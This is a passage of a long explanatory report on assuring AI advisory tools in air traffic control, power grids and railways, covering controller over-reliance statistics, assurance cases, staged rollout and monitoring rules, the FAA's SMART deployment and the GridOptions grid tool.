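In the worked trial with explanations, d′ was 2.12 and 10% of advisories were wrong, so the odds that an advisory was right were 9 to 1. At the adviser's usual error rate of 5%, the odds are 19 to 1, and her threshold for accepting an advisory falls by ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ 2.12, or 0.35 standard deviations. She then accepts 95% of the right advisories instead of 90%, and 31% of the wrong ones instead of 20%. If only 1% of advisories were wrong, she would accept 61% of the wrong ones. The number of accepted errors per 1,000 advisories still falls, from 20 in the trial to about 16 at a 5% error rate and 6 at 1%, but cutting the tool's error rate tenfold cuts accepted errors only about threefold.

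Nobody has measured how far controllers adjust in this way. An advisory directs attention to a particular pair of aircraft, whereas a radiologist has to find the tumour, so rarity may matter less in a control room. But busy people also tend to miss the failures of reliable automation, as in the experiments that Lee and See reviewed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people were substantially worse at noticing such failures when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten, which is another reason not to plant the first error early in a trial.

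Refresher sessions with planted errors might help, but probably by making controllers more cautious rather than better at judging advice. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested inserting known cases into simulated screening. This changed how readily people reported tumours, but there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from normal tissue. Greater caution towards the adviser may still be worthwhile. Having the planner also check advisories would help less than one might expect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who work with the same rare events tend to make the same mistakes, so a second check may not catch what the first one missed.

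The tool may also get worse over time. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens with an aid that might become less reliable without warning. They were told to press a button if they thought it had. After 100 trials, an aid that started at 90% reliability had to lose 4.6 percentage points for participants to have an even chance of reporting the drop, compared with 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75%.

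Some of this gap reflects false reports. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid when there was none, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. Even so, these participants had been watching for a decline, and controllers will have other things to do. A service provider that relies on controllers to notice a decline, without monitoring the tool after launch, is taking a considerable risk.

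### How controllers judge their present tools

Trials are too short to reveal what controllers learn about a tool over years of use. To study this, Procter and Rouncefield used ethnography, observing people at their ordinary work and talking to them about it. They watched controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, and analysed the transcripts for common themes.

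The controllers knew roughly where their tools made mistakes. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another thought that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but took more care in situations where it had caused trouble before. Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern trust contours, because a controller's trust in a tool rises and falls with the situation.

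Controllers learn these contours partly from colleagues in their watch, who share tips and discuss why they use a tool as they do. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) add that controllers use their understanding of how a tool works and, when in doubt, compare its output with that of other tools. Controllers are trained never to rely on tools alone.

Trust between colleagues also varies. Controllers may leave some handovers implicit and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster when they work with someone whose style they know well. They are more formal and cautious with someone who has only recently qualified, but they can still rely on the newcomer's training and validation. Procter and Rouncefield call this institutional trust. The adviser would also be a newcomer, so controllers' first impressions of it would depend on what they think of the process that approved it. A pass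 in Machine Basic Training might help, although instructors agree only moderately on the grades.

A questionnaire would not capture most of this. The controller who found 90% of a tool's behaviour spot on might mark 90% on EUROCONTROL's trust scale, but that score would not show which behaviour made up the other 10%. Questionnaires also measure each person's trust separately, whereas the watch shares some of this knowledge. If its most experienced members retired, the others could lose useful warnings about the adviser without any change in their trust scores.

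### What present tools can't show about AI

The fieldwork can't show how often controllers miss a tool's mistakes, because controllers can't describe an error they never noticed, and an observer probably wouldn't notice it either. Procter and Rouncefield point out that air traffic control is safe even though its tools are imperfect, and conclude that AI tools needn't be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when to trust them. The claim that air traffic control is safe with imperfect tools is well supported, but it is much less certain that controllers could recognise when to trust AI.

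Carvell and colleagues note that most current tools only warn of conflicts. A controller who dismisses a false warning still has her own plan. An advisory, however, proposes a plan, and she may accept it without doing the thinking that would have exposed a fault. How controllers respond to warnings is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to advice.

Comparing tools also works only if they don't fail together. The adviser and the conflict-detection tool might both assume a typical mass for aircraft A, and so both show the climb as safe. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found that, in simulated air traffic control, a simpler aid could help people when a more highly automated one failed, but could make matters worse if the simpler aid failed too.

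Controllers also need to see errors to learn where they occur. UK controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, according to Procter and Rouncefield. At 20 advisories an hour, a controller working that minimum would receive 280 a month. About 12 of them would be wrong advisories for climbs or descents, so she would soon learn to be careful with those manoeuvres. But she would see a fault that affects one advisory in 10,000 only about once in three years. Among 50 such controllers, one would see it about every three weeks. They could warn one another, but only if somebody recognised the fault and the developer hadn't retrained the model in the meantime.

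### Combining the evidence

For the example adviser, the following plan would combine trials, repeated measurement, observation and replication:

1. Observers spend several weeks with controllers who use the present tools. They note which checks controllers make and which faults they expect, so that researchers can plant realistic errors.
2. Researchers run the trial with controllers from several watches, using pass criteria that they have fixed beforehand.
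3. The same controllers return after three and six months, having practised with the adviser in between. For half of them, the share of wrong advisories falls from 10% to 5% and then 2%. For the rest it stays at 10%, which separates the effect of rarer errors from that of familiarity.
4. A team with no stake in the tool repeats the trial at another centre, with the same measures and enough controllers to detect the effect that matters.
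5. Once the adviser is in service, observers return to see whether controllers still make the checks recorded at the start.

The third step takes the most time because, at an error rate of 2%, a controller has to receive 200 advisories over ten hours to see four wrong ones. Without this step, the reviewer would have no evidence about the conditions closest to real service.

The results may well disagree, and the disagreements can be informative.

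| Disagreement | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores rise while controllers accept more wrong advisories | Trust has outgrown the tool's reliability | Go by the accepted errors, and change the display or the training |
| Controllers catch errors in the first trial but miss them six months later | Checking has lapsed because the tool is familiar or its errors are rarer | Use the later figure to estimate the risk |
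| Controllers accept advice in the simulator but ignore it on shift | They were cooperating with the researchers, or the tool doesn't suit the work | Ask them why before claiming any benefit |
| Observers see careful checking, but logs show accepted errors | Controllers check the wrong things, or the tools share a fault | Find out what information would have revealed the errors |
| A second team gets a different result | The teams tested different things, or one trial was too small | Compare the tasks, measures and sample sizes before averaging the results |

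When experiments disagree, the more realistic one isn't necessarily right, as a dispute over automation in nuclear control rooms illustrates. An analysis of 18 studies had found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators on a full-scope simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested automation failure, because the fault was a valve that didn't close, while the software supporting the operators kept working. They also objected that eight crews in each condition might be too few, and that the measure of awareness partly tested general knowledge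 of the plant.

Wickens and Onnasch worked on the original analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their point about the valve is convincing. Software that helps operators manage faults should be useful when a valve sticks, but that is little evidence of what happens when the software is wrong. They accept that few of the earlier studies involved professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the question as still open. A second team testing the example adviser could make the same mistake by using a pilot's radio failure. Controllers might handle the emergency well with the adviser's help and still accept a climb that it should not have recommended.

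## Making the case for approval and watching the tool in service

The developer of the example adviser (invented, like all its numbers) now has test results, trial logs, questionnaires and observers' notes. An authority has to use this material to decide whether controllers may use the tool on real traffic. An assurance case is a structured written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The service provider has to assess the safety of the change anyway, and an assurance case lets a reviewer see which conclusions depend on which results.

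### How an assurance case works

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "controllers accept no more than 20% of wrong advisories". Evidence is a record relevant to the claim, such as the log of a simulator trial. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because the trial resembled real work closely enough. Counter-evidence is anything that casts doubt on the claim or the argument. For example, if one advisory in ten was wrong in the trial but far fewer are wrong in service, the trial differed from real work in a way that weakens the argument, even if the log is accurate. The developer should include counter-evidence, because a reviewer who discovers it independently will wonder what else is missing.

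The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a teaching case on the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an online tool for building these arguments. In its hypothetical scenario, the agent has passed Machine Basic Training and recommends clearances to a controller in one live sector run from Swanwick. No such trial has taken place, and the two agents with published exam results, Hawk and Falcon, both failed on safety.

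The agent in the scenario is a small neural network with about 8,320 parameters. In training, it earned rewards for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them near their routes and not giving excessive commands. The top claim is that its behaviour is explainable enough for the controllers who supervise it, the engineers who investigate its failures and the regulators who evaluate the trial. The Alan Turing Institute suggests four lines of argument:

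- **Rewards.** Engineers analyse how the balance of rewards shaped the agent, for example whether it learned to put safety margins before short routes.
- **Controllers.** Experiments compare workload and response times with and without explanations, to check that the explanations help.
- **Limits.** Tests before the trial establish where the agent performs well. During the trial, software watches for unfamiliar traffic and signs of low confidence.
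- **Governance.** The trial has entry and exit criteria, procedures for incidents, and an oversight board that can continue, modify or halt it.

The case also includes questions whose answers could weaken it. The agent trained on clean, complete data, but live radar data and flight plans can be late or missing, perhaps with no obvious sign to the agent or the controller. If the training rewards gave too little weight to a rare danger, the agent would be consistently wrong, and explanations might not reveal the error.

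The argument from governance doesn't really support the top claim about explainability. Good oversight may catch problems when explanations are poor, which is a reason to think the trial is safe, but it doesn't make the agent more explainable. An agent could also give clear and accurate reasons for unsafe clearances. A developer seeking approval therefore needs a top claim about safety, with explainability as part of the support for it.

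### A case for the example adviser

Suppose the developer has added the climb check, stopped the tool from offering solutions to the closest conflicts and retrained the model, and these changes have cut wrong advisories from 5% to 0.1%. The top claim might be that, in two named sectors with no more than 25 aircraft in each, controllers who use the adviser lose separation no more often than they do without it. Four sub-claims support this claim.

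| Sub-claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No more than one advisory in 1,000 is wrong | Tests on days and traffic that the model has never seen, including slow climbs | Recorded traffic contains few heavily loaded aircraft |
| 2. Controllers accept no more than 20% of wrong advisories | Simulator trials with planted errors | The trials were small, and errors were much more common than in service |
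| 3. When a controller accepts a wrong advisory, she or another safeguard usually corrects it in time | Timed scenarios and tests of the climb check | A busy controller may have less than a minute to notice a slow climb |
| 4. The service provider will notice if any of this stops being true, and will withdraw the tool | The monitoring plan and a rehearsal of withdrawal | Reviewers may not be able to tell which advisories were wrong |

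The second sub-claim is the weakest. In the earlier worked trial, controllers with explanations accepted exactly 20% of wrong advisories, which leaves no margin. Making the tool more accurate also makes this claim harder to support. Under the signal detection model used earlier, controllers who fully accounted for the lower error rate would lower their threshold by ln(999 ÷ 9) ÷ 2.12, or 2.2 standard deviations, and accept about 92% of wrong advisories. A trial in which 10% of advisories were wrong can't rule that out.

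The acceptance rate matters even though errors are rare. At 500 advisories a day across the two sectors, one is wrong every two days. If one in 100 accepted errors leads to a loss of separation, the adviser causes a loss about every 1,000 days when controllers accept 20% of its errors, and about every 217 days when they accept 92%. The third sub-claim may not help much if it relies on the same controller, because someone who didn't check the advisory may not watch the climb either. The developer should therefore put more effort into safeguards that work without the controller's attention, such as the climb check, than into another small trial.

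### Introducing the tool in stages

Some of the missing evidence can only come from live traffic, so the service provider needs to collect it while limiting the harm the tool can do. The following plan for the adviser has four stages, and the provider sets the conditions before the first begins.

| Stage | What happens | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden running | The adviser receives live data, but controllers don't see its advisories | No more than 8 of 15,000 advisories are wrong | More than 8 are wrong; the developer finds the cause and starts again |
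| Supervised trial | Controllers in one sector see the advisories while a second controller watches | The second controller has found no new type of error, and simulator sessions support the 20% limit | An advisory contributes to a loss of separation, or a new type of error appears; return to hidden running |
| Limited use | Controllers in two sectors use the adviser without the extra observer | Six months pass without an unexplained alarm, and controllers work as well as before without the tool | The monitoring alarm sounds; return to the supervised trial |
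| Wider use | More sectors join, each after its own hidden running | No further stage | The developer retrains the model, or a fault appears that other sectors may share; return to hidden running |

The limit is set at 8 errors because, if one advisory in 1,000 were wrong, 15 errors would be expected in 15,000 advisories, and the chance of seeing 8 or fewer would be about 4%. An adviser with half that error rate would still fail the test about a third of the time, so the provider may prefer a longer run, which would better distinguish the two error rates.

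Hidden running can't show how controllers respond to the tool's advice, because they never see it. The supervised trial can, but one sector receives about 250 advisories a day, and only seven or eight would be wrong in a month, too few to judge how controllers handle wrong advice. Nobody can responsibly plant wrong advisories in live traffic, so the provider has to continue the simulator sessions alongside the trial. Controllers may also check advisories more carefully while a colleague is watching them.

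The teaching case includes a dedicated safety officer, observers from the Civil Aviation Authority and a recording of every recommendation and response. It does not specify who may halt the trial or on what basis. The control-room supervisor should be able to switch the adviser off at once without proving that it is faulty. A board that includes people with no stake in the tool should decide whether to restart it.

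The provider also has to be able to withdraw the tool in practice. If it raises the traffic limit because the tool saves time, controllers may no longer be able to manage without the tool, and the "go back" column becomes useless. The limit should stay at what controllers can handle unaided, at least until the tool has been through a long period of limited use.

### A monitoring rule

During limited use, the service provider wants to know if controllers have begun to accept more of the adviser's errors. At 500 advisories a day, they receive 15,000 in 30 days, of which about 15 are wrong. Suppose the provider investigates whenever controllers have accepted seven or more wrong advisories in a 30-day period. If they accept each wrong advisory with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm is

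P(7 or more accepted) = Σ C(15, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 15,

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* advisories from 15.

| Over-reliance | Wrong advisories accepted, on average | Chance of an alarm in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 6 | 39.0% |
| 60% | 9 | 90.5% |

The rule is good at detecting a threefold rise but would probably miss a doubling in the first month. It also has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the threshold to six would catch more real changes but would raise the monthly chance of a false alarm to 6.1%.

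These figures assume exactly 15 wrong advisories in every period. If the number varies randomly around 15, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 3.4%, and the chance of detecting a rise to 60% falls to about 79%. The calculation also treats the decisions as independent. If one controller receives five advisories with the same fault, she may well accept all of them, so real counts will vary more than the formula predicts.

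An alarm doesn't show whether the controllers or the software changed. If the number of wrong advisories tripled to 45 and controllers still accepted 20% of them, the alarm would sound about 82% of the time. The provider therefore has to count all wrong advisories as well as the accepted ones.

The Alan Turing Institute suggests monitoring how often controllers override the agent. Override rates could reveal that controllers have stopped using a tool, but they are almost useless for detecting over-reliance when errors are rare. If controllers using the adviser went from accepting 20% of its wrong advisories to accepting 60%, their overall acceptance rate would rise by only 0.04 percentage points.

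### Finding out which advisories were wrong

The monitoring rule depends on knowing which advisories were wrong, which is hard to establish afterwards. If a controller accepts a risky climb and the aircraft happens to climb well, the radar recording looks normal. The aircraft never flies a climb that the controller rejects, so someone has to simulate what would have happened.

The provider needs software that replays every advisory with slower climbs, different winds and delayed responses, and controllers who then judge the suspicious ones. Reviewing a random sample won't work, because a sample of 500 from the month's 15,000 advisories would contain a wrong one only about 40% of the time. The replay must not reuse the adviser's own predictions, or it will repeat the adviser's mistakes. For an accepted climb, it can use the rate the aircraft achieved. For a rejected one, it could estimate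 the rate from a later climb by the same aircraft.

Reviewers will tend to find wrong advisories more easily when controllers rejected them than when they accepted them, because a rejection gives reviewers a reason to look. This makes over-reliance seem lower than it is. Suppose over-reliance rises to 60%, but the review identifies only half of the wrong advisories that controllers accepted. The chance of an alarm then falls from 90.5% to about 13%. The provider can estimate how many wrong advisories reviewers miss by adding known bad ones to the replayed recordings, where they can't harm anyone, and checking how many the reviewers find.

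Some events, such as a single loss of separation after an accepted advisory, should trigger an investigation that day rather than be left for a monthly count. Software can also withdraw advice automatically when traffic looks unfamiliar or data stop arriving, an approach the Alan Turing Institute lists under "circuit breakers".

### SMART's rapid expansion

The FAA also introduced SMART, the American system for planning routes and schedules, in stages. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest better routes and departure times. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes it as predictive, not generative, AI.

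Several people review each recommendation. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington pass recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The centre sends them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Airlines can also decline a new route.

The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and planned a 90-day evaluation before wider deployment. It added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). On 10 November, the 50th day of the evaluation, it extended use to all 22 en route centres. The FAA said SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four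 flights a day, and the FAA's announcement included no figures for poor suggestions.

Delta Air Lines, which supports the project, said that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. This 86% acceptance rate suggests that managers found the advice useful, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 were good or whether the other 8 were bad.

The controllers' union, NATCA, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had not been involved in SMART's design, testing or implementation and couldn't comment on its effect on the workforce. The union isn't opposed to the idea. Its president said in April, in remarks reposted by the International Cessna 120-140 Association, that controllers lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". Leaving the union out was a missed opportunity, since its members could have explained how a sudden change of routes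 affects the sectors that receive the traffic.

More than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and they cited research on automation bias. Their questions resemble the contents of an assurance case. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk document, what training staff had received, how it recorded overrides, and which measures it would use to judge the success of the 90-day evaluation. Four days later, 23 Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

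The nationwide expansion led to another letter on 24 November, in which 24 House Democrats objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They also mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. Davis reports that officials said they had tested the system in phases, trained employees and carried out assessments before expanding it.

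The letter also cited the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion, as a reason for public distrust. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford traced the failure to a contractor's installation of network equipment, so it is not evidence against SMART's advice.

Bedford gave a fuller reply at a House hearing on 1 December, which MeriTalk reported in *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because the airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. He added that SMART was separate from the systems controllers use and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was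 ready to expand, Bedford didn't name any. Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, argued that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, the labour groups would be saying so too.

Bedford's point about separation is a good reason to ask for less evidence than a conflict-resolution tool would need, but it doesn't remove the need to set conditions in advance. Testing on more routes may have been sensible, since a tool that works around Washington could fail elsewhere, but the FAA could have done this with hidden running. Without published benchmarks, outsiders can't tell whether the first 50 days went well enough to justify the expansion. SMART could also affect controllers indirectly, for example by sending many flights around a storm through the same sector, so the evaluation should measure controllers' workload as well as minutes and fuel saved.

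### Loss of skill

A tool that performs well for years creates a different problem, because controllers get less practice at doing the work themselves. If the controller in the earlier example accepts 95% of her 280 advisories a month, she works out only 14 solutions herself, down from 280. She still gives the clearances, so an observer might not notice any change until the tool fails during heavy traffic.

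In the *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, 2026), the working group expects controllers to lose skill where tools take over managing conflicts or making sense of the traffic without keeping controllers engaged in planning and monitoring. Like Bainbridge, it objects to designs that leave people with only the rare, complex cases.

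IFATCA's main remedy is to keep controllers actively involved, with automation that recommends and explains. The example adviser does both, yet a controller could accept its headings all day without forming a plan. The Alan Turing Institute's teaching case describes the same drift from controlling to monitoring in tools that only advise, and warns that explanations meant to keep the controller engaged can also distract her. IFATCA's report is evidence that controllers fear losing their skills, but it presents no measurements of how much or how quickly skills decline.

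The report is more specific about failures. It calls for clear modes of operation, fallback procedures, training with degraded equipment, and displays that help controllers take tasks back quickly. The provider could switch the adviser off for one hour in ten, which would give the controller in the example about 28 more conflicts a month to solve herself. Quiet hours are the safest time to do this but provide the easiest practice, so she would need the simulator for the hard cases, including a failure at peak traffic. The provider should test her unaided work before the adviser arrives and every six months afterwards, because otherwise it can't tell whether she is getting enough practice.

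IFATCA also doubts that developers are working on the right tools. Its working group suggests that researchers may expect too much of AI in the controller's core tasks, such as separation, and sees more potential in better predictions and in processing voice and images. It would accept extra workload from a new tool only if safety and resilience clearly improved, and it doesn't consider shorter delays a sufficient measure. By these criteria, SMART is a promising use of AI because it makes predictions, but the FAA's figures on time and fuel don't show whether it improves safety or resilience.

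The group argues that controllers can't reasonably be held fully accountable for errors from opaque or poorly integrated automation that they had no power to change. This challenges the usual assurance that a human makes the decision. The group wants designers, manufacturers, regulators and service providers to share responsibility according to what each actually controls and knows. Representative April McClain Delaney raised a similar concern about SMART when she asked the FAA who is accountable when something goes wrong, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

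An assurance case could help to establish who is responsible if each claim has a named owner. Suppose the developer signs the claim that one advisory in 1,000 is wrong, and the service provider signs the claim that controllers have time to check. If an investigation finds that one in 100 was wrong, or that the provider had raised the traffic limit until nobody could check, the controller's decision to accept the clearance only partly explains what happened. The law may still treat the controller as responsible, and members of IFATCA's group are preparing articles on legal liability.

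## Applying the framework to power grids, railways and nuclear plants

Software also advises the people who run power grids, railways and nuclear plants, and they too remain responsible for what happens. Some methods developed for air traffic control, such as counting how many wrong advisories operators accept, work just as well there. Others depend on things another industry may lack, including a licensing syllabus, realistic simulators and an authority that can review a new tool before anyone uses it.

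### Which parts of the AI Act apply

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A tool that helps operators keep power lines from overloading probably qualifies, because overloads can damage equipment and cause blackouts. The developer might claim the exemption for AI that doesn't materially influence decisions, but that is hard to argue for a tool meant to propose decisions.

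The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Tools already in service by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that introduces a tool early may avoid the duties for years.

Direct coverage involves less outside checking than aviation's indirect coverage, although it sounds stricter. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets developers assess their own compliance, whereas in air traffic control the national authority can choose to review the safety assessment before the tool enters service. An electricity company that wants similar scrutiny may have to arrange it voluntarily.

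The Act applies to railways in much the same way as to aviation. Article 106 amends the EU's rail interoperability directive, so the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rail rules. The Omnibus set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU product law already regulates, but the detailed requirements for rail still depend on those future rules. A 2013 regulation requires railway companies to assess the risks of any significant change and have an independent body check the assessment. A developer could already use that procedure to present evidence about over-reliance.

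Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list nuclear plants, but they supply electricity, so an AI safety component in a plant's control room may fall under the same entry as one for the grid. Lawyers could dispute whether "supply" includes generation. In practice, the plant's nuclear licence conditions will probably matter more.

### A framework for three sectors

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control together. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIoDP, a European research portal. Its team includes staff from Swiss Federal Railways and from two transmission system operators, TenneT and RTE. (These companies run high-voltage grids. They are called grid companies below, to avoid confusion with the operators who work for them.)

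*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) presents the project's framework. The team combined ideas from engineering, psychology and philosophy using ARCADIA, a method for designing complex systems. They first identified the people and systems a tool would interact with, then its functions, and finally how its components would fit together. The framework has three main parts: the situation in which someone must decide, the decision process shared by human and AI, and an assessment of whether the AI is trustworthy.

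The framework gives the tool eight functions. The tool determines the current context, anticipates events, assists the operator, communicates with the operator, selects how the operator and the AI share the work, learns from the operator, checks compliance with rules and monitors the AI's behaviour. The operator and the AI can share the work in three ways: the AI only informs and suggests, both make decisions and act, or the AI carries out whole tasks that the operator has chosen. These arrangements roughly follow the progression in EASA's levels of AI.

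Two parts of the framework would need changing before a control room could use them. The first is that the tool learns from operators during service. It could pick up their mistakes, and EASA's proposed rule for aviation wouldn't allow such learning. The second is that a regulatory officer assesses whether the final decision complies with standards. A controller who must turn an aircraft within a minute can't wait for that assessment, so an automatic rule check or a later audit would be more realistic.

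Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in the three sectors and found that they had similar characteristics and similar criteria for judging them, especially in railways and air traffic control. The effects of the decisions were mostly specific to each sector. This supports using the same measures of reliance across sectors but setting different limits for each. A 20% rate of accepted errors may be tolerable if the usual result is a late train, but not if it is a loss of separation.

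The paper's case study applies the framework to GridOptions, a tool TenneT already uses, to identify missing functions, but it isn't a trial. CORDIS reports that the project has since demonstrated the framework in all three sectors and improved three open simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show an assistant for grid operators with an alarm function. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to use such alarms to warn operators in advance when the AI has little confidence in its actions. These warnings would help with the problem of silence discussed earlier, but the published results don't show whether operators notice bad advice.

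### GridOptions and its choice of plans

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, where operators increasingly have to deal with congestion, meaning more power than a line or transformer can safely carry. If an overloaded line fails, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too. Operators therefore try to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one component, which engineers call N-1 security.

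*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the main remedies for overloads. Operators can switch connections at substations to reroute power. They can also pay power stations to change their output, known as redispatch, but this takes time to arrange. In critical situations they may isolate part of the grid, which relieves the overload but leaves less backup if something else fails.

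GridOptions suggests switching plans for up to the next 24 hours. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *C2*, it calculates power flows fast enough to screen every relevant arrangement of connections. It then uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for several good but different plans instead of a single best one. Its objectives include keeping power flows within limits and the plans simple. The plans were significantly better than both taking no action and the strategies operators already knew.

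The grid operator starts with a table showing what will happen if nobody intervenes, finds the hours with congestion and adds the tool's plans to compare them. In an invented example, one plan reduces the worst load from 112% to 97% of the limit with two rounds of switching, while another reduces it to 88% with five. The operator can weigh the wider margin against the extra work, then open a drawing of the substation to see which switches to use. This approach, called evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against several options instead of a recommendation to accept or reject.

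Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this reduces over-reliance and under-reliance. It may help when one plan is worse than the others, because the operator can compare them. But every plan in the table is based on the same forecast. If the forecast omits a power station, all the plans may be unsafe, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

The method of testing also has to change, because learning assurance is designed for trained models and the published description of GridOptions is about calculation and optimisation. Here the developer should focus on whether the power-flow calculations are accurate, whether the objectives include everything that matters, and what happens when the forecast is wrong. Koster notes that operators must also consider voltage and grounding, which are not among GridOptions' listed optimisation objectives.

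### What operators do with GridOptions

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in a grid company's control room in one passage and "one of the first" in another. The second description is safer, but either way GridOptions is one of the few AI advisers that operators in any of the four sectors already use at work.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use the tool. Each completed 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions based on Madsen and Gregor's trust scale, which was also the starting point for EUROCONTROL's questionnaire. Task success averaged 90 out of 100. Four operators completed everything without difficulty and the other four asked for some help, but nobody failed a task. Trust averaged 69.2 out of 100, which the researchers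 consider moderate.

Three of the operators then tried less structured tasks. They gave the tool an average usability score of 91.7, and their workload score was 0 out of 100, which suggests that the tasks were much easier than a busy shift. The researchers had also chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the earlier tasks. The study is good evidence that operators can navigate the tool, but it can't show whether they rely on it appropriately because, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, it included no situations where the tool gave poorer advice.

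Koster observed eight operators in a regional TenneT control room during two half-shifts and spoke to four of them. Operators consulted GridOptions to compare its plans with their own judgement. They also compared forecasts with live readings, market prices and the weather before deciding. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours and included no explanation of why a problem would occur.

One incident shows why these checks matter. A line reached 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion. When the load rose to 120%, the operator used a simulation of the live grid to test two ways of rerouting the power, and neither worked. The operator then isolated part of the grid as a temporary solution and arranged redispatch with two producers. The cause was a facility producing 70 megawatts after declaring it would produce none. GridOptions doesn't appear in Koster's account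 of the incident, but if the operators had used it to plan ahead, its plans could have contained the same error as the forecast.

Other grid companies are at very different stages. NESO, Great Britain's system operator, reports that when existing tools for rearranging grid connections run a full alternating-current power-flow calculation, they are too slow for planning within or between days. It also reports that the tools' interfaces are poorly suited to control rooms. Swissgrid describes an AI tool that decides which reserve power the Swiss grid needs and activates it automatically. The tool's operators don't accept or reject individual recommendations, so researchers can't measure over-reliance by counting acceptances and would have to test whether operators notice a wrong action and intervene.

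### NLR's seven-step cycle

The Netherlands Aerospace Centre, NLR, has developed an assessment method that is meant to work outside aviation too. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, illustrate it with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, the tool described earlier that orders arrivals and departures at an airport. The method has seven steps:

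1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria. The team assessed seven areas, including safety, human factors and liability, against current operations.
2. Describe the whole system, including the people and procedures around the tool.
3. Identify conditions that could vary, such as a distracted controller, a slow pilot or unusual wind.
4. Combine these conditions into critical scenarios.
5. Assess each area in those scenarios, using methods that range from workshops to simulator trials.
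6. Evaluate the results together and rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. An uncertain result can cover two or all three ratings.
7. If the uncertainty prevents a decision, improve the assessment and return to step 5.

In one critical scenario, the assistant predicts that a departure can take off before the next arrival lands, and changes the order. The controller is distracted and doesn't notice the change. When she looks back at the screen, she follows the new order and clears the departure, but by then the arriving aircraft is too close and has to abandon its landing. A test of the prediction alone would miss this problem, because the prediction may have been correct when the assistant made it.

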